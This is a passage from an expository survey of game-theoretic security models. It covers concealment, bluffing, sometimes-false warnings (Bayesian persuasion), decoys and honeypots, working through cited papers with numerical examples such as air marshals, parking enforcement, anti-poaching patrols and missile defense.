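She can instead put six guards at the first site and four at the second whether or not the first is fragile. An attack on the first site then succeeds 80 percent of the time if it is fragile and 40 percent if it is ordinary. This averages 50 percent, the same as at the second site, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. If he picks at random, he succeeds 65 percent of the time when the first site is fragile, compared with 72 percent under the open plan. When it is ordinary, he succeeds 45 percent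 of the time, as before.

Powell shows that this kind of pooling generally occurs when an extra guard achieves no more at a more vulnerable site than elsewhere. The defender then cares more about secrecy than about protecting the weak site, and she allocates her resources in the same way however vulnerable it is. Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as a form of secrecy, although the attacker can see every guard.

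When an extra guard helps more at the vulnerable site, protecting that site may matter more than concealing its weakness. If each guard reduced the attacker's chances there by 10 points, five guards would bring them down to 42 percent, below the 45 percent at the other site. The defender could then let him see exactly how vulnerable both sites were. She therefore has little reason to hide a weakness she can easily repair, and much more reason to hide one if extra spending would draw attention to it without fixing it.

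### Disguising a patrol

Police forces use plainclothes officers and unmarked cars, which should have little value if commitment is as useful as many security models suggest. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) explains their appeal with the example of a small police station that protects three districts, A, B and C. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker chooses one district. If the district has no patrol, he gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If it has a patrol, neither side gains or loses anything.

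Suppose first that the police show all their patrols and the attacker knows the odds of meeting one in each district. With one patrol, the police do best to guard A and B half the time each. The attacker then expects to gain 6 in either district, so the police lose 6 on average.

With two patrols, the police cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. The attacker can then expect 1/8 × 12 = 1.5 in A or B and 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 in C, so the police lose 1.5 on average wherever he goes.

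Now suppose that on two-patrol days the police disguise one of the patrols. The attacker sees one patrol every day, so he can't tell how many there are. On two-patrol days the police guard A and B all the time and leave C empty. If the attacker chooses A or B, he expects 6 on one-patrol days and nothing on two-patrol days, an average of 3. This is more than the 2 he could get in C, so he keeps attacking A and B. The police still lose 6 on one-patrol days, but on two-patrol days they lose nothing instead of the 1.5 they would have lost by committing openly. Their average loss over all days falls from 3.75 to 3.

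In this game the police can hide a patrol but can't fake one. If they show only one patrol, it is real, but others may be hidden. This is therefore partial secrecy rather than a bluff.

The advantage disappears if the police gain more from catching the attacker in C. Suppose catching him there is worth 8 to them, while his payoffs stay the same. If they commit openly to the same odds as before, all three districts are equally attractive to him. Guo and colleagues assume he breaks the tie in the police's favor and attacks C, so the police average 1/4 × 8 − 3/4 × 2 = 0.5. If they disguise a patrol, he still attacks A or B, and they get 0.

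The police lose only 0.5 if the attacker breaks the tie by choosing C, but they would still lose 1.5 if he attacked A. They can make C slightly more attractive by moving a little coverage to A and B, which brings their loss as close to 0.5 as they like. They can't use C this way if they hide the second patrol, because the attacker then never attacks C.

Guo and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game of this kind, every type of defender does at least as well when she can disguise her resources as when she commits openly. Commitment has no special value in a zero-sum game, since the attacker's best reply is always the one that hurts the defender most. If he doesn't know how many patrols she has, he may choose a reply that works well against the average defender but not against the one he faces.

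The theorem doesn't guarantee that she gains anything. In a second result, Guo and colleagues consider defenders with similar enough numbers of patrols that they would all spread them over the same targets. There is then an equilibrium in which the attacker behaves the same way whatever he sees, and disguise does no better than open commitment. When the two sides' interests differ, commitment can do much better.

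Guo and colleagues also compared the two policies in randomly generated games with 20 targets and between one and eight patrols. Each of the defender's payoffs was a weighted average of the negative of the attacker's payoff and a random number. A weight of 1 on the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum. Secrecy did better on average only when that weight was above about 0.93. They consider most security problems close to zero-sum and think this helps explain why real security forces use both policies. But they concede that zero-sum models are only approximations, partly because each side may be indifferent to the other's costs.

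These games also leave out deterrence, because the attacker has to attack something. In the police example, suppose that he can stay at home and that attacking lowers his payoff by 2. If he sees two patrols, he stays at home, because no district is worth more than 1.5 to him. The police then lose nothing on two-patrol days whether or not they disguise a patrol, so secrecy no longer gives them an advantage.

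If an attack costs the attacker 4, disguise has a different benefit. When he sees one patrol, he can't tell whether a second is hidden, so he expects to gain only 3, less than the attack costs, and stays at home every day. The police avoid losing 6 on one-patrol days, when showing their true numbers would have invited an attack. A single station therefore benefits on its weak days from disguising its strength on its strong days. If the one-patrol and two-patrol forces belonged to different towns, the stronger town would have no reason to spend anything on a disguise that helps only its neighbor.

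### Ambiguity about weapons

Countries sometimes seek the same protection by leaving others unsure whether they have advanced weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, call this "deterrence by doubt" and give Iraq under Saddam Hussein as an example. Saddam had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had none, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. Israel's ambiguity about nuclear weapons may have a different purpose, to deter enemies without an open declaration that could bring sanctions or start an arms race.

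In their model, a small power can pay to develop weapons, but the effort may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who never attacks an unarmed country, a hawk, who attacks even if the country is probably armed, or an opportunist, who attacks only if he thinks it is probably unarmed.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an armed country may refuse inspections. It might otherwise welcome inspectors, in which case refusal would look like weakness and the unraveling described in the previous section would begin. Baliga and Sjöström prevent this by adding a second secret. The small power's leader has a small chance of being "crazy", the sort of person who might share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can verify whether she has weapons but not whether she is crazy. If armed countries normally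 refuse inspections, a leader who reveals her weapons may look crazy, since a crazy leader gains most from keeping them in peacetime. The big power may then attack to remove them. The model therefore has an equilibrium with no inspections as well as one with full disclosure.

Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on cases where weapons are cheap enough that disclosure would encourage a country to arm. With full disclosure, opportunists attack any country they find unarmed, so every small power tries to develop weapons. With ambiguity, an unarmed country already has some protection, so if weapons are expensive enough, a normal leader will sometimes not develop them. Ambiguity can therefore reduce proliferation, and in some cases the big power prefers it too, whether its leader is a hawk, a dove or an opportunist.

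Doubt about whether a country is armed deters attackers only if some countries do arm. Suppose an opportunist would gain 3 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 5 by attacking an armed one. He stays away only if the chance that the country is armed is above 3/8. If every small power relied on doubt and saved its money, that chance would be zero and he would attack.

Ambiguity also leads opportunists to make mistakes. Some with a lot to gain may attack a country that turns out to be armed, though an inspection would have deterred them. Others with less to gain leave unarmed countries alone. Whether the small power is better off overall depends on how many opportunists there are of each kind.

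*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) gives another reason for ambiguity. A country may face one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were becoming strong. Any clear announcement would provoke one of them. The country stays ambiguous in equilibrium under some conditions, which depend on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

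In cyberwarfare, a defender may want to signal that she can retaliate, but she can't be sure who attacked her. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) find equilibria in which she gains from sending noisy signals about her ability to retaliate. In some of them she deters attacks, but in another she gains by inducing more attacks.

### What the attacker has to know

In every equilibrium where a known mix of types protects the defender, the attacker must estimate that mix roughly correctly. In the police example, the attacker chooses A or B because he knows that the police have only one patrol on half of all days. If he thought they had two patrols on four days in five, he would expect only 1.2 from A or B and would attack C, which the police leave empty on two-patrol days. On such a day they would lose 2, more than the 1.5 they would have lost by committing openly. The police know how often they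 have two patrols, but not how often the attacker thinks they do.

Guo and colleagues tested their solutions against attackers who misjudged payoffs by up to 20 percent, and against attackers who picked a target at random up to 20 percent of the time. The defender's strategy stayed close to the best available, but in both tests the attacker knew the prior odds of each type.

Some attackers may have no estimate of the odds that a target will be defended. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a paper on American policy toward Taiwan, models a great power that leaves others unable to put a probability on whether it would defend a smaller partner. China and Taiwan each assume the worst, so China holds back as if the United States would intervene, and Taiwan invests in its own defense as if it would not. In the model, ambiguity deters better than a firm promise because a promise would tempt Taiwan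 to spend less on defense.

An attacker may also not consider that the defender could be hiding something. Zhuang and colleagues criticize an earlier model of missile deployment because its attacker does not know that the defender can choose secrecy, and so never revises his beliefs. A defender can fool such an attacker repeatedly. Zhuang and colleagues rarely found equilibria with secrecy or deception, although both are common in practice. They suspect that this is partly because game theorists assume fully rational players who share the same knowledge of the game. If so, much real bluffing may work because attackers are less suspicious than game theorists assume, and it could stop working as attackers learn.

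A defender who bluffs also risks being found out. In the case with an attack cost of 8, the bluff costs her 2, and she loses another 10 on average if the attacker discovers that she has no patrols. Real patrols would cost her 4. Looking at the first period alone, she should therefore bluff only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. This calculation leaves out any damage to her credibility. Zhuang and colleagues did not model such damage, but they suggest that it could make a bluff that helps now hurt later.

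Even if nobody investigates, a bluff stops working once too many weak defenders use it. In the first section's example of 900 weak and 100 strong defenders, the attacker leaves a defender alone only if he is less than 37.5 percent sure that she is weak. If all the strong defenders put up a sign, the signs deter him only if fewer than 60 weak defenders put one up too. But the other 840 or so have the same reason to bluff, so to keep the signs working, weak defenders would need a way to commit in advance to bluffing only occasionally.

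## Models of warnings that are sometimes false

A defender with many targets can publish a rule for her warnings, which commits her to bluffing only occasionally. The rule allows some false warnings, but few enough that an attacker who hears a warning still has no reason to attack.

Economists call the theory behind such rules Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduce it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If she learns nothing, she acquits everybody. If the prosecutor's investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. But he can choose an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those implicated are guilty,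 so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows how he designed the investigation and why.

In general, a sender publicly commits to a rule for turning facts into messages. The receiver knows the rule and updates his beliefs accordingly. Bayes' rule requires that his beliefs after the various messages average out to his initial belief. The judge is 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages to her initial 30 percent. She convicts when she is at least 50 percent sure, so the prosecutor gains by making her exactly that sure about as many defendants as possible.

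### False announcements on aircraft

In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) apply this idea to air marshals. In one version of their example, 9 marshals protect 20 equally important flights, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. If the attacker attacks an unguarded flight, he gets 1 and the defender gets −2. If he attacks a guarded flight, he gets −1 and the defender gets 1. If he doesn't attack, both get 0.

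Without warnings, he expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 from an attack, so he goes ahead. She expects 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 2 = −0.65. With one more marshal she could have reduced his expected gain to zero.

Now suppose that he has boarded a flight but can still change his mind. The captain either announces that a marshal is on board or says nothing. Under the defender's published rule, the captain makes the announcement on all 9 guarded flights and on 9 of the 11 unguarded flights, chosen at random.

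An attacker who hears the announcement knows that 9 of the 18 flights with announcements have a marshal, so his estimate of the chance that he faces one rises from 45 to 50 percent. His expected payoff from attacking falls to zero. Xu and colleagues assume that he then doesn't attack, and the defender could ensure this by making slightly fewer false announcements. The 2 flights without an announcement have no marshal, and he knows this, so he attacks and she loses 2. He boards one of these flights only a tenth of the time, so her average payoff is −0.2.

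| What the captains do | Flights on which he would attack | Defender's average payoff | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never announce a marshal | 20 of 20 | −0.65 | 0.1 |
| Announce only real marshals | 11 of 20 | −1.1 | 0.55 |
| Announce real marshals and 9 false ones | 2 of 20 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Complete honesty is the worst of these policies for the defender, because the attacker learns which flights he can safely attack and avoids those where she would catch him.

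False announcements leave the attacker no worse off than silence. He attacks a tenth as often but gains 1 every time, so he still averages 0.1. The attacks he forgoes would have gained him nothing on average, and the defender would have lost 0.5 on each. An attacker who knows the rule is never worse off for hearing the message, since he can ignore it. Xu and colleagues prove that when the defender picks the best rule for herself, the attacker doesn't gain from the message either.

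The defender needs a good estimate of the attacker's payoffs. If success were worth 1.2 to him, he would ignore the announcements and attack on every flight. To deter him, she would have to cut the false announcements from 9 to an average of 7.5. That would leave an average of 3.5 flights without an announcement and an average loss of 0.35, still much lower than 0.65. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's payoffs can therefore make fewer false announcements as a safety margin.

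### When warnings help

To see whether false warnings can help, consider the odds at which the attacker breaks even. If an attack at those odds would hurt the defender, she gains by talking him out of it. Xu and colleagues turn this into a condition on four payoffs. When the attacker would otherwise attack, warnings strictly help if

defender's gain from a catch × attacker's gain from a success < defender's loss from a success × attacker's loss from a catch.

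In the example, 1 × 1 is less than 2 × 1. The condition tends to hold when a successful attack hurts the defender more than it benefits the attacker, or when prison hurts the attacker more than catching him benefits the defender.

If the inequality is reversed and the attacker would otherwise stay away, the defender gains by luring him in. Suppose she gains 2 if she catches him and loses 1 if his attack succeeds, while he gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 1 if he is caught. If she guards a target 60 percent of the time, he stays away and both get nothing. She could instead publish a rule under which she warns him on a third of the days when a guard is present and otherwise says nothing. A guard is then present on half of the silent days, so he breaks even by attacking, and a few more warnings would give him an expected gain. He attacks on the silent days, which are 80 percent of the total,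 and her payoff averages 0.4. Her warnings are always true, but her silence leads him to attack when he would otherwise have stayed away. Xu and colleagues suggest that a defender might have such payoffs at a fake target, where she has little to lose.

In a zero-sum game the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the defender gains nothing from warnings or lures. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof. The attacker can ignore the defender's messages and play a strategy that guarantees him a certain average payoff whatever she does. Since his gain is her loss, no message can reduce her average loss below that amount, and she can already limit it to that amount by saying nothing. For instance, if the defender lost only 1 from a successful attack on an aircraft, she would lose 0.1 on average with or without the announcements.

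In a zero-sum game the defender should tell the attacker as little as possible. A warning can't help in such a game, because the models of warnings compare it with silence, and it tells the attacker more than silence would. This is consistent with the finding by Guo and colleagues that disguising patrols works best in games close to zero-sum. They compare disguise with showing the attacker every patrol, so a disguise can help by reducing what the attacker learns.

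The police station in the previous section did better when it disguised a patrol. It would do just as well if it published its plans for one-patrol and two-patrol days but never revealed which kind of day it was, so the police gain by hiding the number of patrols.

### Messages before the attacker picks a target

The air-marshal rule works because the attacker hears the announcement after boarding. If the airline published the day's announcements in advance, the attacker would book one of the 2 flights without an announcement, and the defender would lose 2 every time. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that messages that arrive before the attacker chooses don't help the defender if the placement of the guards is the defender's only secret.

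Xu, Freeman and colleagues explain the reason in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016). Each message leaves the attacker with some set of odds, and the defender could have committed to the set most favorable to her from the start without sending a message. They find an exception when she can send different messages to different attackers. A railway could announce ticket inspections separately at each station, so that a fare dodger hears only the announcement for his own station. In their example of a firm trying to keep a start-up out of its market, separate messages raise the firm's chance of success from 55 to 87.5 percent.

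Early messages can also help if the defender has another secret. In an example by Rabinovich and colleagues, a ranger protects two rhinos in a reserve with two lowland pastures and two mountain pastures. Each day the rhinos occupy either the two lowland pastures or the two mountain pastures, one rhino in each, and they choose the lowlands 55 percent of the time. The ranger tracks them by radio tag and guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. A poacher gains 2 if he finds an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if he finds a guarded one, and loses 0.5 if he finds none. The ranger loses 10 if the poacher kills a rhino.

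If she says nothing, the poacher goes to the lowlands, where he expects to gain 0.05, and she loses 2.75 on average. She can instead make a public statement every morning under a published rule. On a tenth of days, she reveals that the rhinos are in the lowlands. On the rest, her statement leaves him thinking the rhinos are equally likely to be in the lowlands or the mountains, so he expects to gain nothing and stays home. Her average loss falls to 0.5, and she never has to say where she is posted.

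Rabinovich and colleagues also simulated about 2,500 random games. Disclosure helped more when the two sides' payoffs were less strictly opposed and when the defender's private information could take more forms. They suggest the gain exceeds 40 percent in at least half of all general security games, but they shifted every payoff to lie between 0 and 1, and a different shift would have changed the percentage.

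### Parking inspectors

Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, propose a more everyday use. A driver will park illegally if the chance of a fine is below 1/3, but the city has only enough inspectors to raise that chance to 1/4, so the driver parks illegally if the city says nothing. If the city uses a street sign or an app to tell drivers truthfully whether an inspector is near, it deters this driver a quarter of the time.

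The city's best rule is to display a "high enforcement" message whenever an inspector is near and two-thirds of the time when no inspector is near. When the message is showing, the chance of a fine is then exactly 1/3, and the city deters the driver three-quarters of the time.

The message is never a lie, even though no inspector is near two-thirds of the times it appears. It states only that the risk is high, and the risk at those times is 1/3, compared with an average of 1/4. A captain who announces a marshal on an unguarded flight is lying, but a defender who is unwilling or legally forbidden to lie could word her warnings like this message.

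The rest of the time, the city displays "enforcement as usual", and a driver who knows the rule can work out that there is no risk. Hernández and Neeman compare this to a moratorium on enforcement. They say people in Tel Aviv widely believe the city suspends parking enforcement between Friday and Saturday evening.

When drivers differ in how much risk they will accept, the rule may backfire. Suppose that a risk of 1/4 deters 50 percent of drivers, a risk of 1/3 deters 60 percent, and a risk of zero deters nobody. Displaying the warning three-quarters of the time then deters 45 percent on average, fewer than the 50 percent deterred when drivers are told nothing. The rule works if small risks deter few people and some critical level of risk deters many. Hernández and Neeman think this pattern is common and cite policing studies and gambling experiments in support, but acknowledge that the question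 is empirical.

They are less hopeful about street crime, because the police can hardly indicate that an officer is nearby without sending one. They think the method is better suited to parking, tax evasion and, to some extent, speeding. They also concede that real people are less rational than the drivers in their model.

### Warnings that attackers miss

In South Africa, conservationists fly drones with thermal cameras over national parks at night to look for poachers. A drone can turn on its lights to suggest that a ranger is close, whether or not one is. *To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the detection software misses a poacher or trees hide the lights from him.

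An attacker who misses a warning may think the defender stayed silent. If the attacker in the air-marshal example failed to hear one announcement in five, he would attack an average of 5.6 flights out of 20 instead of 2. The defender's average loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.29. This is a smaller proportional rise than that in attacks, because some of the extra attacks would be on guarded flights.

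Bondi and colleagues simulated ten sites guarded by one ranger and three drones. The defender lost more when the software missed poachers than when poachers missed the drones' lights. As the share of poachers that the software missed rose from zero to 90 percent, the defender's payoff fell by 210 percent if she assumed perfect detection, but by only 12 percent if she allowed for the misses. When poachers failed to see the lights, the corresponding falls were 18 percent and 1 percent. In a simulation based on a real park, with a detection miss rate of 30 percent, a defender who ignored the misses did worse than one with no drones.

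A defender who allows for missed detections sends rangers to check important sites even when the drones have seen nobody. She also has drones sometimes turn on their lights when they have detected no one. This can work because a poacher doesn't know whether a drone has seen him. But the drones have to be reasonably accurate to be worth having. In the simulations, two or three drones were more useful than an extra ranger when the drones missed 30 percent of poachers, and less useful when they missed 80 percent.

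### Keeping to the published rate

All these rules work only if attackers believe that the defender follows them, and she has an incentive to cheat. Once attackers obey the captains' announcements, she could order announcements on the 2 silent flights as well and prevent every attack that day. If attackers came to expect this, they would learn nothing from the announcements and would attack on every flight, and her payoff would return to −0.65.

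Hernández and Neeman expect reputation to stop the defender from misusing warnings, since a city that does so loses the power to deter future drivers. Xu, Freeman and colleagues likewise argue that attackers can learn the defender's rule for issuing warnings through repeated play. But only attackers who ignore a warning find out whether it was true, and if the rule is working, few attackers ignore warnings. Guo and colleagues object that attackers would need unlimited surveillance to learn how a defender's messages relate to her guards, which they consider unrealistic when she can hide some of the guards.

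Outsiders can more easily count the defender's warnings. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender whose receivers see only how often she uses each message, so she can swap messages between cases without anyone noticing. In the air-marshal example, the defender could keep to 18 announcements and 2 silent flights but put marshals on the silent ones. An attacker who took silence to mean there was no marshal would run into one, and her average payoff would be 0.1 instead of −0.2. Attackers who anticipated this would stop trusting the silence. The defender most wants the attacker to choose the flights he most wants to avoid, and Lin and Liu prove that a sender can't credibly convey any useful information when the two sides' interests are opposed in this way.

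The parking rule avoids this problem if the city cares only about how many people park illegally. Moving a "high enforcement" message from one street to another doesn't change how many drivers it deters, so the city has no reason to cheat. Drivers need only check that the message appears three-quarters of the time. But a city that also wants revenue from fines would be tempted to display "enforcement as usual" wherever an inspector was waiting.

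When counting messages isn't enough, someone has to check whether individual warnings were true. In the rhino example, Rabinovich and colleagues assume that the reserve logs the ranger's activities and statements and that people can verify them afterwards. For air marshals, an outside auditor could choose at random which unguarded flights get an announcement, and report a month later how many announcements were false. That would confirm the rate of false announcements without revealing which upcoming flights are unguarded, though passengers might be unhappy to learn that half the announcements were false.

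## Models of decoys and false targets

False warnings work only while attackers trust them, but a decoy can protect a real target even from an attacker who knows how many decoys there are. If only one of five identical sheds holds ammunition, the attacker has to either spread his effort over all five or attack only some and risk missing it.

*False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) models the use of decoys as a game. The defender has a single object and divides her budget between protecting it and building decoys. The attacker chooses how many targets to attack. Both sides are fully rational and know each other's resources, but the attacker can't tell which target is real.

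### How many decoys to build

Suppose each side has 10 units to spend and each decoy costs 1. If the defender builds n decoys, she has 10 − n units left to protect the real object. The attacker knows n and divides his effort equally, so he puts 10/(n+1) into each of the n+1 objects. The contest formula from the first section, a/(a+e), then becomes

chance of destruction = 10 / (10 + (n+1)(10−n)).

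| Decoys | Protection for the real object | Attacker's effort per object | Chance that he destroys the real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The chance is lowest when the product (n+1)(10−n) is highest. The two factors always sum to 11, so the product peaks when they are as close to equal as possible, at 5 × 6. Each decoy uses up a tenth of the defender's initial protection, but the first halves the attacker's effort on the real object, while the tenth reduces it by only 9 percent and leaves her with no protection.

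With protection alone, she would need 30 units to cut the chance to 0.25. Decoys are this effective only because they are cheap. If one cost 5 units, half her budget, building it would leave the chance at 0.50, and at any higher price it would raise the chance.

The best number of decoys in this example doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. If he had 30 units, four or five decoys would still be best, and they would reduce his chance from 0.75 to 0.50.

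### Spreading effort or gambling

The attacker could instead put all 10 units into one of the five objects. With four decoys and a protection of 6, he would pick the real object one time in five and then destroy it with probability 10/16. His overall chance of success would be 0.125, half of what it is when he spreads his effort.

An attacker can do better by attacking only some of the objects when the outcome depends more on effort and less on luck. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-attitude-based defense strategy considering proactive strike, preventive strike and imperfect false targets*, call the exponent in the contest formula the contest intensity. If it is 2 instead of 1, an attacker who spreads his effort over all five objects succeeds only 10 percent of the time, because 2 units of effort on each object achieve little against the defender's 6. His best plan is to attack two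 of the five at random, which succeeds 16 percent of the time. The defender should still build four decoys.

### Decoys that attackers can recognize

In *Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys* (1968), Hershaft studied attackers who can partly tell decoys from real targets. Peng, Levitin and colleagues add this possibility to the contest model in *Defending simple series and parallel systems with imperfect false targets* (2010). Their attacker detects each decoy with some probability, ignores those he detects, and chooses how many of the remaining targets to attack. Peng and colleagues calculate when decoys are worth building, given their cost and how easily the attacker detects them.

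In the example above, if the attacker recognizes each decoy half the time, four decoys are still the best number, but his chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.38. If he recognizes 90 percent of them, the defender should build none. A single decoy would raise his chance slightly above 0.50, because he usually ignores it and she has given up a unit of protection to build it.

An attacker can recognize a decoy in several ways. Wu and colleagues give the example of dummy missile launch sites, which may look right but have a different spectrum from the real site in satellite images. The attacker can also identify the real site when it fires a missile. *Is it wise to leave some false targets unprotected?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2013) considers decoys that are much easier to destroy than the real object. The attacker strikes twice, first to destroy as many decoys as he can and then to attack whatever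 is left. If 2 units were enough to destroy all four decoys, he would have 8 left for the real object and succeed 57 percent of the time. The defender may therefore have to protect some of the decoys too.

In *Defending a single object against an attacker* (Peng, Zhai and Levitin, 2016), the attacker can spend part of his budget on intelligence, and the defender can spend part of hers on disinformation. The chance that the attacker detects a given decoy depends on both amounts.

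If the attacker spreads 10 units of effort evenly over five objects, only 2 reach the real one, so he would give up as many as 8 to learn which it is. If reconnaissance takes 3 units, he can put the other 7 into the real object and succeed 54 percent of the time. The defender should then be willing to move 2 units from protection to disguise, leaving 4 for protection, if that makes reconnaissance useless. The attacker would have to spread his effort again, and his chance of success would fall to 33 percent.

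Disguise becomes expensive when the attacker has many sources of information. *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma* (Fuchs and Khargonekar, 2011) models a drug dealer who hides his stock in a community center or his own warehouse. The police can raid only one. They have several informants but know that the dealer can bribe informants to lie.

If the informants always know where the drugs are, he sometimes uses the warehouse and bribes all of them to name the community center. He does this only if the bribes cost no more than he gains by sending the police to the wrong building. If that gain is worth 10 to him and each bribe costs 2, he will bribe as many as five informants. With six, he stops lying and always uses the community center. The "lemma" is a maxim attributed to R. V. Jones, a pioneer of scientific intelligence, that deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information.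 A dummy launch site likewise has to fool the attacker's cameras, heat sensors and spies.

### Attackers who suspect nothing

In the models so far, decoys have worked against an attacker who knew about them. Other models assume the attacker doesn't know that the defender can deceive him, which makes deception look more valuable.

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, estimate the value of hiding missile interceptors in a hypothetical North Korean attack on South Korea and Japan. They first calculate the damage if the attacker sees the whole defense. Next, they work out the attacker's best plan as if the hidden interceptors did not exist. Finally, they place the hidden interceptors where they best defend against that plan.

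In their most demanding scenario, with known launch sites, the expected damage depends on what the attacker can see:

| What the attacker sees | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| All interceptors, and which missiles each will try to stop | 456.1 |
| Where all the interceptors are, but not which missiles they will try to stop | 394.4 |
| Where the land-based interceptors are, but not the ships | 355.5 |
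| Nothing | 152.2 |

Without any defense, the damage would be 829.9. Brown and colleagues put the value of complete secrecy at 303.9, the difference between the first and last rows. Two-thirds of this value comes from the last step, in which the defender knows the attacker's plan and the attacker plans as if there were no defense.

Zhuang and colleagues criticize this missile model because its attacker doesn't suspect that ships may be hidden. In a standard game, the attacker wouldn't know where the hidden ships were, but he would know that there might be some and plan accordingly.

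Brown and colleagues explain their assumptions with a small case in which two interceptors defend two targets against two missiles, and neither interceptors nor missiles ever fail. The defender can assign one interceptor to each target or both to either target, and the attacker has the same three options for his missiles. The defender loses nothing if their choices match and one target if they don't.

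If he sees her choice, he avoids matching it and always destroys a target. If her choice is hidden but he knows she has interceptors, both sides do best to choose at random. Their choices match a third of the time, so she loses two-thirds of a target on average. If he doesn't know the interceptors exist and she can predict his plan, she loses nothing. Secrecy therefore saves her a whole target against the unsuspecting attacker and an average of a third of a target against the one who knows about the interceptors. Brown and colleagues describe complete surprise as a best case for the defender, so their figure is best read as an upper limit.

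### Fake and hidden cameras

The same assumption matters in *Optimal Deceptive Strategies in Security Games* (Yin, An and colleagues, 2013), which models a defender with some real cameras and a budget for deception. She can spend the budget on fake cameras or on hiding real ones. The attacker sees through each deception with some probability. He watches for as long as he likes and then attacks the target that looks best to him, without considering that she might be deceiving him.

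Suppose a defender has two equally valuable parking lots and one real camera. Without deception, she does best to move the camera between them at random, and she catches a thief half the time. If she can afford to hide the real camera in one lot and put a fake in the other, the thief chooses the lot that seems to have no camera, and she catches him every time.

Yin and colleagues prove that the defender never needs more than one hidden camera and should never put a fake camera on the target that the attacker will choose, because a fake there catches nobody. Fakes on other targets make those targets look less attractive and help steer the attacker toward the one with real protection. In the paper's simulations, deception gave a larger advantage when it was less likely to fail.

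A thief who knew about this plan would go to the lot with the visible camera. The defender could respond by changing which lot has the fake, but the thief could then ignore what he saw and toss a coin to choose a lot. The defender has one real camera for two lots, so she would catch him half the time, as she did without deception. Yin and colleagues leave attackers who reason about deception to future work.

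Fake protection can still deter an attacker who knows about it if he is free to stay away. *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare* (Lin and Washburn, 2010) models two surveillance towers with only enough soldiers to staff one. An understaffed tower looks the same from outside, so the defender can switch her soldiers between the towers at random. Suppose an insurgent gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 2 from a detected one. If staffed towers detect everything and empty ones nothing, he expects to lose 0.5 by attacking near either tower, so he stays away from both. If he lost only 0.5 from a detected attack, he would attack near both. Lin and Washburn find that switching is useful unless insurgents lose little when detected and undetected attacks do the defender enormous harm.

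### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service that also lets the defender watch whoever attacks it. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so any contact is a sign of an intruder.

Suppose one real server stands among three decoys and an intruder tries them one at a time. If the decoys only waste his time, he eventually reaches the real server. If they raise an alarm that lets the defender shut him out, he reaches it only if he happens to try it first, a 25 percent chance. Honeypots can also help the defender learn who is attacking. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game by Basak and colleagues in which the defender deploys honeypots over several stages and tries to identify the attackers they attract.

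Attackers have tools for spotting honeypots, which often keep default settings or implement only part of a protocol. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a signaling game with a detector that sometimes catches a deceptive message and sometimes raises a false alarm.

Suppose 80 of 100 machines are honeypots, and an attacker gains 10 by breaking into a real machine and loses 5 by breaking into a honeypot. With no other information, he expects to lose 2 per attack, so he stays away. But suppose he has a detector that flags 80 percent of honeypots and 20 percent of real machines. It leaves 16 honeypots and 16 real machines unflagged, and he gains 2.5 on average by attacking one of these.

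The defender can respond by making her real machines look like honeypots. If the detector flags 80 percent of them too, only 4 real machines remain among 20 unflagged ones. The attacker's chance of picking a real machine is then back to one in five, and the detector no longer helps him. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layering several deceptions, uses the term "two-sided deception" for making honeypots look real and real machines look like honeypots. It describes a two-machine game in which this gives the defender a small advantage if changing either machine's features costs the same.

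Researchers have recently used two games to examine how much the attacker's reasoning matters. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs with Deception* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) models an intruder who moves through a network toward a valuable machine. The defender can place fake targets, which look valuable, and traps, such as a repaired flaw that still looks exploitable. The intruder doesn't know that either exists.

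If the attacker always takes the quickest route, fake targets work at least as well as traps and can work better. One likely reason is that a fake target can change where he is heading, whereas a trap works only if it is on his route. If he moves more randomly, neither works better than the other, and deception helps the defender less.

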